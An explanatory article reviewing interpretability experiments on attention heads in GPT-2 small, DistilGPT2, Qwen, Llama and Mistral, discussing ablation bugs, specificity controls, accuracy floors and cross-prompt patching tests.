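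The identity of the five heads is another reason for caution. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ranks heads by how strongly they attend in the induction pattern on repeated random text. Its top five for GPT-2 small are in layers 5, 6 and 7, and none is among Huang's five, although Huang's task is a form of induction. This could be because several induction heads can find the missing word, so removing one has little effect, whereas an early head that prepares every token for later layers may have no substitute.

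In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) removed heads from the first layer (layer 0) of another model, OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Removing five heads selected for their attention pattern on ordered sequences, such as days and months, lowered accuracy by 80.5 percentage points. Removing five random heads from the same layer lowered it by an average of 57.5 points, so most of the damage did not depend on which heads Xu chose.

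Huang's layer-matched groups did much less harm, so being in an early layer can't by itself explain the 0.412 nats. The five heads are unusual even within their layers, but that could be because they do a general job for every kind of text.

A ranking of heads that read images was also stable but did not prove task-specific. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* reports that the top-100 lists from two halves of the data were almost identical. The researchers then forced the heads on each of 12 such lists to attend to one picture in a grid of four, and measured how much this shifted the model's answer toward that picture. No list steered the answer significantly better than random heads from the same layers.

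That study also shows why Huang's 1,000 draws were worthwhile. Steering scores for single random sets from matching layers ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so comparing the same heads with only one random set could have made them look excellent or useless.

But when the researchers stopped the heads from attending to the image, two of the 12 lists had effects 17 to 19 standard deviations above the average of 250 random sets. The researchers also tested sets chosen to cause general damage, such as whole layers. These scored at most 0.025, against about 0.125 for the better of the two lists. Huang made no such comparison, which would show whether disabling the five heads hurts copying more than disabling other heads that cause general damage.

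Another useful control would match the size of the change. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removing a block of an image model with a disturbance of the same size, and attributes only the extra damage from removal to the block's content. For a head, a researcher could add a random vector to the residual stream, with the same length as the head's output. If that hurt copying as much as removing the head did, the damage from removal would be weak evidence about what the head writes.

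### Ablating after the output projection

Huang's first finding concerned the ablation code. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces its own list of 64 numbers, its mixture of value vectors. The output projection combines them:

output = W₁z₁ + W₂z₂ + … + W₁₂z₁₂

where zₕ is head h's list and Wₕ is the part of the projection matrix that multiplies it. Setting zₕ to zero removes one term from the sum. The faulty code waited for the finished output, which has 768 numbers, and set 64 of those to zero.

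A toy layer with two heads shows the difference. Each head produces one number, z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 1, and the projection turns them into two outputs:

- First output: z₁ + 3z₂ = 5
- Second output: z₁ − z₂ = 1

Removing head 1 should change the outputs from (5, 1) to (3, −1). The faulty method instead sets the first output to zero, giving (0, 1). This also removes head 2's contribution of 3 to the first output and leaves head 1's contribution to the second output in place.

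This is why the two methods' effects had almost no correlation (0.057) on the discovery half. Their top-five lists shared no heads, but two random lists of five from 144 would also share none about 84% of the time, so the faulty list matched the other no better than a random list would. The methods differed by an average of 0.067 nats per head. That is only about a sixth of the chosen heads' effect of 0.412, though Huang calls the two comparable. But it is more than twice the average effect of a random head, so an error of that size could easily reorder most of the ranking.

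A stable ranking would not reveal this mistake. The faulty code zeroes the same 64 numbers on every prompt, and some groups of 64 will matter more than others, so the scores could agree well between halves while describing slices of the layer's output instead of heads. Rerunning the code can't expose the error either. When Huang reran the corrected experiments, the saved results matched byte for byte, and a deterministic rerun of the faulty code would likewise repeat its errors.

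The correct procedure dates from at least 2022, when *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* defined ablation as replacing the head's own result vector with zeros. *The Hook System*, a documentation page for the interpretability library TransformerLens, gives an example that zeroes one head while the heads' values are still separate. Researchers who write their own code can check, as Huang did, that the intervention changes only the chosen head's part of the projection's input.

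### Accuracy at the floor and near the ceiling

GPT-2 small got none of the 200 sums right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy on arithmetic. If Huang had measured specificity with accuracy, any head whose removal hurt copying would have looked perfectly specific. For example, if removing a head cut copying accuracy from 99.5% to 80% and left arithmetic at 0%, the head's specificity would be 19.5 points, even if it mattered for every prediction.

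Scores just above a floor are also hard to interpret. In one test in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026), ablation reduced OLMo 1B's accuracy from 1% to 0.25%, which is a fourfold reduction but a drop of only 0.75 percentage points.

On the copying task, accuracy might not change even if log-probability falls. GPT-2 small was right 99.5% of the time, but its average log-probability of −0.83 nats corresponds to a probability of only about 44%. Subtracting 0.412 nats lowers that to about 29%, which can still be the highest probability of any word.

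Xu found this pattern in a task where the model has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. OLMo 1B was right 99.6% of the time. Removing the five heads selected for the task lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, but the average logit advantage of later years over earlier ones fell from 5.0 to about 3.

Log-probability avoids these limits, but it does not make the two tasks fully comparable. Suppose removing a head lowers the correct token's logit by 0.5 and changes nothing else. On arithmetic, where the correct answer typically has a probability of about 0.06%, the log-probability falls by almost exactly 0.5. On copying, where the typical probability is 44%, it falls by only about 0.31. The fall is smaller because the correct word makes up much of the total that the softmax divides by, so lowering its logit also shrinks that total and offsets part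 of the loss. The head would then have a specificity of −0.19, even though removing it changed the logits identically on both tasks. Huang's contrast may therefore understate how specific the heads are, and reporting the logit changes as well would help to settle this.

The 0% score also makes the arithmetic result hard to interpret. The model can't add these numbers in the first place, so a head that lowers the probability of the right sum from 0.06% to 0.045% can't be disrupting successful addition. It may only make numbers less likely after an equals sign.

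### Specificity in DistilGPT2

Huang repeated the experiment on DistilGPT2, a six-layer model trained to imitate GPT-2, and the specificity test passed. The table compares the runs with 200 prompts per task. Effects are in nats, and the arithmetic row is the copying effect minus specificity.

| Measure | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying accuracy | 99.5% | 90.0% |
| Rank correlation between halves | 0.974 | 0.957 |
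| Chosen heads, effect on copying | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads, effect on copying | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Layer-matched heads, effect on copying | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Chosen heads, effect on arithmetic | 0.273 | 0.094 |
| Specificity (copying minus arithmetic) | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| p-value for specificity | 0.078 | 0.001 |

The two models have similar rank correlations, and in both the chosen heads far exceed the controls on copying. They differ mainly in how much the chosen heads matter for arithmetic. Three of DistilGPT2's five chosen heads are also in layer 0, and it also got every sum wrong, so a model can still pass the test with heads in early layers and a floor score on the control task. But Huang did not rerun DistilGPT2 with 500 prompts, the step that weakened the result for GPT-2 small.

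Both models are small and belong to the same family, so the results may not carry over to larger models or other designs. Huang also used only zero ablation, which may have removed a constant that later layers rely on for both tasks. The rank correlation comes from a single split of prompts that all follow one template. It shows that the ranking holds when the words change, but other splits might have put different heads in the top five, and other sentence forms might have changed the order.

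The choice of control task also limits the DistilGPT2 result. The copying task ends in an English word and the arithmetic task ends in a number, so a head that helps the model predict common words of any kind could pass the test.

A control task that the model can do would be more informative. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) used ordinary text as its control. Zeroing four layer-0 heads in a language model cut its accuracy on the target task from 84.3% to 15.1%, while zeroing four others from the same layer left it at 84.7%. The loss on ordinary text rose by about the same amount, 0.117 nats for the first four heads and 0.096 for the others. General damage therefore can't explain why only the first four mattered so much for the task.

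## Arithmetic and time prompts: moving a head's output into another prompt

A good control task can show that a head matters mainly for one task, but not what the head contributes to it. Suppose removing a head ruins a model's answers only to questions like "What time is it 3 hours after 4:00?" The head might carry the instruction to add, keep track of the numbers, or raise the probability of whatever answer the model has already reached. Quirke's 2026 stress test takes a head's output from a prompt that asks for one operation and patches it into a prompt for another. If the output carries the instruction to add, patching it into a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

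Quirke tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on five families of prompts, with 25 prompts in each:

| Family | Operations | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | Add, subtract, multiply, divide | What is 12 − 3? |
| Compare | Largest, smallest, middle, closest, farthest | Which of four numbers is the largest? |
| Digits | Odd, even, prime, composite | Is 7 odd or even? |
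| Dates | Before, after | Which of two dates comes before the other? |
| Times | Add hours, subtract hours | What time is it 3 hours after 4:00? |

A sixth family, used as a control, contained factual questions, such as naming a capital city. Three models and six families make 18 combinations, which Quirke calls cells.

### The selectivity score

Quirke zeroed each head and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell in every family. A head's score for its target family is

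selectivity(h) = damage to the target family − largest damage to any other family

Quirke then combined the five highest-scoring heads in each cell into a set and scored the set in the same way. For Qwen, zeroing the time-prompt set lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.875 nats on time prompts and by 0.486 nats on the worst-affected control family, giving a selectivity of 1.389. A drop of 1.875 nats leaves an answer with about 15% of its original probability, and a drop of 0.486 leaves it with about 62%, so the five heads also matter outside time prompts, but much less.

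The top-five set was cleanly selective in 13 of the 18 cells. In two more it was selective but did wider damage, and in three it failed. Mistral's set for maths failed, doing 0.951 nats of damage to maths and 0.953 to another family. A single first-layer head explains most of the damage to maths, since zeroing it alone did 0.877 nats of damage. Qwen's set for dates, which also failed, includes a first-layer head that Bair and colleagues had found important for many tasks in the same model. Zeroing that head lowered accuracy by 40.5 percentage points on maths tests and 43.5 on programming.

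No single cut-off reproduces the label "clean". Llama's set for dates is labelled clean, with target damage of 1.206 nats and worst control damage of 0.721, while Mistral's set for digits is labelled broad, with 0.543 and 0.240. If a set passed whenever its worst control damage was less than half its target damage, 12 cells would pass, but some of them would not be among the original 13 clean cells.

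A head also scores poorly if several prompt families need what it does. Adding hours is a kind of addition, so a head that carried "add" in general would probably hurt both maths and time prompts, and score poorly on both. Heads that supply the numbers have the same problem. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that only a few heads in Llama-3-8B matter for simple sums. Each copies a number or the operator to the last token, where later feed-forward layers produce the answer.

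Head 21 in layer 16 and head 13 in layer 15 are among the heads that copy numbers. Bair and colleagues independently found the same two heads in Llama-3.1-8B, where they accounted for most of the 40.6-point fall on GSM8K. Neither is in Quirke's maths set for Llama, though head 21 ranks first in the set for times and head 13 ranks fifth in the set for dates. The five heads chosen for maths together account for only 0.166 nats of damage. Selecting heads for damage to one family of prompts may have left out the heads that arithmetic depends on most.

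### Four kinds of evidence

Quirke distinguishes four properties that researchers often treat as support for the same claim about a head:

- **Necessity:** removing the head damages the target task much more than other tasks.
- **Decodability:** a simple classifier can tell from the head's output what the prompt asks for.
- **Same-prompt repair:** after ablation, putting the head's own output back restores the answer.
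- **Cross-prompt transfer:** the head's output from one prompt makes the model perform that prompt's operation in another.

The Qwen time heads meet the first condition. For the second, Quirke's classifier averages the outputs for each family of prompts and assigns a new prompt to the family with the closest average. Using the combined outputs of five heads, it identified the correct family 76% to 93% of the time, depending on the model and family. Random heads from the same layers did at least as well at separating the families, so this is weak evidence that the chosen heads have a special role.

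A classifier may also fail to decode the operation even when the family can be decoded. For Mistral on comparison prompts, a classifier using the combined outputs of the five heads identified the family 91% of the time, but one using the leading head's output alone identified the type of comparison only 4% of the time.

To test repair, Quirke zeroed a head at every token, including the tokens of the answer, then restored its original output at only some of them:

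recovery = (damage when zeroed everywhere − damage left after restoring) / damage when zeroed everywhere

The leading Qwen time head is head 0 in layer 0. Restoring it over the second half of the prompt repaired 0.82 of the damage, while restoring it at the answer tokens repaired only 0.06, so this head acts while the model processes the question. The second head in the set, in layer 21, acts at the answer tokens, where restoring it repaired all the damage. A high score for the whole set therefore doesn't mean that its five heads do the same job.

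### A rise of 1.209 nats and a control of 1.338

The results so far suggest that the layer-0 head may carry the operation in a time question. Quirke patched the head's output at every token of a prompt that adds hours into a matched prompt that subtracts them. This raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209 nats, more than tripling its probability. Without a control, the increase would suggest that the patch had transferred addition.

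The same-computation control moves a head's output between two prompts that require the same operation but differ in wording or context. A patch that carried only "add" should have no effect on a prompt that already requires addition. Yet the source prompt's answer rose by 1.338 nats, slightly more than the 1.209 in the main test. The rise in the main test therefore can't be evidence that the head carries addition.

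Quirke found that the patch also raised other answers consistent with the source prompt's operation, impossible answers, and answers in the wrong format. The control patch reduced the share of prompts on which the right answer ranked first from 62.5% to 50%. The head seems to transfer broad information about the source prompt. This is plausible because the head is in layer 0, where it reads the tokens before any other layer has processed them. Patching it at every position probably carries over the source prompt's wording and numbers along with any sign of the operation.

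The output could still contain information about addition despite this control, because the much larger general effect could hide a small one specific to the operation.

In a same-answer control, the two prompts use different operations but have the same answer, as with 4 + 5 and 12 − 3. If patching the head's output from the first prompt into the second raises the probability of "9", the output may be carrying the answer. If the output carried the addition operation, the patch should lower the probability of "9", since 12 + 3 is 15.

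This makes some results from the control hard to interpret. When Quirke patched Mistral's five comparison heads between prompts with the same answer, the share of prompts for which the model ranked the right answer first fell from 72.5% to 60.0%. In the main test it fell from 73.0% to 64.5%. Quirke attributes this to a broad disturbance, but a real change of operation could also make the shared answer less likely. The same-computation control gives clearer evidence. Patching the leading head improved the source's answer relative to the correct one by 0.236 nats in the main test and by 0.279 nats in this control.

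### Heads that repair but do not transfer

In other cells, the patch had almost no effect, so there was little to check against a control. The table gives results for individual heads where Quirke could repair the damage from ablating them at prompt tokens. A recovery slightly above 1 means the model did a little better than before the ablation.

| Model and family | Head's place in the set | Recovery at prompt tokens | Change in source answer (nats) |
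|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 1st | 0.82 | +1.209 |
| Llama, digits | 3rd | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, compare | 2nd | 0.95 | −0.210 |
| Llama, compare | 3rd | 1.04 | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | 1st | 1.02 | +0.001 |

The contrast between zeroing heads and patching them is clearest for the five Mistral date heads. Zeroing all five caused 0.901 nats of damage on date prompts and at most 0.068 on any other family, and restoring them at prompt tokens undid 98% of the damage. But patching in their outputs from the opposite kind of date prompt lowered the source answer's log-probability by 0.006, and the model still answered every question correctly.

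The leading maths head in Qwen, in layer 23, has a different role. Restoring it at the answer tokens repaired all of the 0.259 nats of damage caused by removing it, while restoring it at the prompt tokens repaired 2%. It seems to support an answer the model is already producing. It is also much less specific to arithmetic when scored on whole answers. Removing it made 9.2% of 120 arithmetic answers wrong, and 10.0% of answers in the worst-affected control family.

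### What the failed transfers leave open

Quirke qualifies the conclusion because only about 8 of the 15 cells for the five computation families received the full transfer test with matched controls. The positive controls, which check whether the method can detect a transfer when there is one, also worked only in some conditions.

In one positive control, the method moved function vectors into prompts that left the task unspecified, which is easier than overriding a prompt that already specifies its task. Opiełka and colleagues and Yang and colleagues also patched heads into prompts that did not clearly specify a task. Quirke's target prompts specify an operation, and most of Qwen's 784 heads can still read it after the patch. A head could help transmit the operation without being strong enough to override the others.

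For the harder condition, Quirke trained a two-layer model from three random starts. The method succeeded in only one of the three, where it found a compact state in the residual stream that could override the prompt. Quirke therefore doesn't claim that the larger models lack a portable instruction, which could be in heads or other components that the study did not test.

Some evidence suggests that Qwen can carry an operation in its residual stream. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) used the same model with the numbers 0 to 15 and the letters a to p. For each number, Shan took the residual stream on a prompt asking for the previous item and subtracted the residual stream on a prompt asking for the next item. Adding this difference to the residual stream on a prompt that asked for the letter after "i" should shift the answer from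 "j" towards "h".

On average, the patch produced 55% of the shift that a full change of operation would cause. A difference from the wrong pair of operations produced 29%, and random vectors of the same size produced about 3%. Roughly half of the effect was therefore not specific to the operation, but a substantial part remained after subtracting the control, unlike in Quirke's time test.

The evidence is narrow, because only one of 36 combinations of wording, symbols and operations passed both rounds of the test. Shan could test only 12 combinations in the first round and 6 in the second, because the model didn't do the tasks reliably enough in the rest, so most of the other combinations were not failed transfers. The result also comes from a single researcher and one model, and the residual stream combines the outputs of many heads and feed-forward layers.

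A transfer can also fail because the model represents the same information differently in the two prompts. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, edited the answers to three-digit sums by changing the residual stream at the last token. To turn 423 into 453, Yan removed the direction for a tens digit of 2 and added the one for 5. Directions learned from other sums in the four hundreds worked, but those learned with a different hundreds digit mostly failed.

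Yan then learned a rotation that lined up the directions from the two contexts. Rotating a direction before adding it restored most of the lost success, while random or mismatched rotations did not. Quirke inserted head outputs without a rotation, so a similar difference in encoding could have hidden a transferable state. Yan's experiment changed digits of the answer, though, so it does not show that a rotation would also allow an operation to transfer.

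### When transfer is a fair test

Cross-prompt transfer is a reasonable requirement for the claim that a head's output causes the rest of the model to add. But many heads do something other than specify which operation to perform. For example, a successor head maps "Monday" to "Tuesday". Patching that output into a sentence about April could make "Tuesday" more likely, but it would not make the model continue the months, because the rule for finding the next item is in the head's weights and the output contains only the result for one prompt.

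The same applies to Qwen's maths head in layer 23. If it raises the probability of whatever answer the model has reached, its output from another prompt should support that prompt's answer rather than transfer the operation that produced it. A better test would check whether the head supports the model's current answer across different families, including when that answer is wrong.

A failed transfer can still be informative for a head that maintains context. Zeroing the leading Mistral date head reduced performance by 0.453 nats, but replacing its output with the output from the opposite kind of date prompt changed almost nothing. Whatever the model uses from this head must therefore be nearly the same in "before" and "after" prompts. The classifier results support this, since the classifier could tell the two kinds of prompt apart from the head's output only 56% of the time, compared with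 about 50% for guessing. There was probably very little information about the operation for Quirke's patch to move. Replacing the head's output with its average over both kinds of date prompt would test this directly, and should do much less damage than zeroing it.
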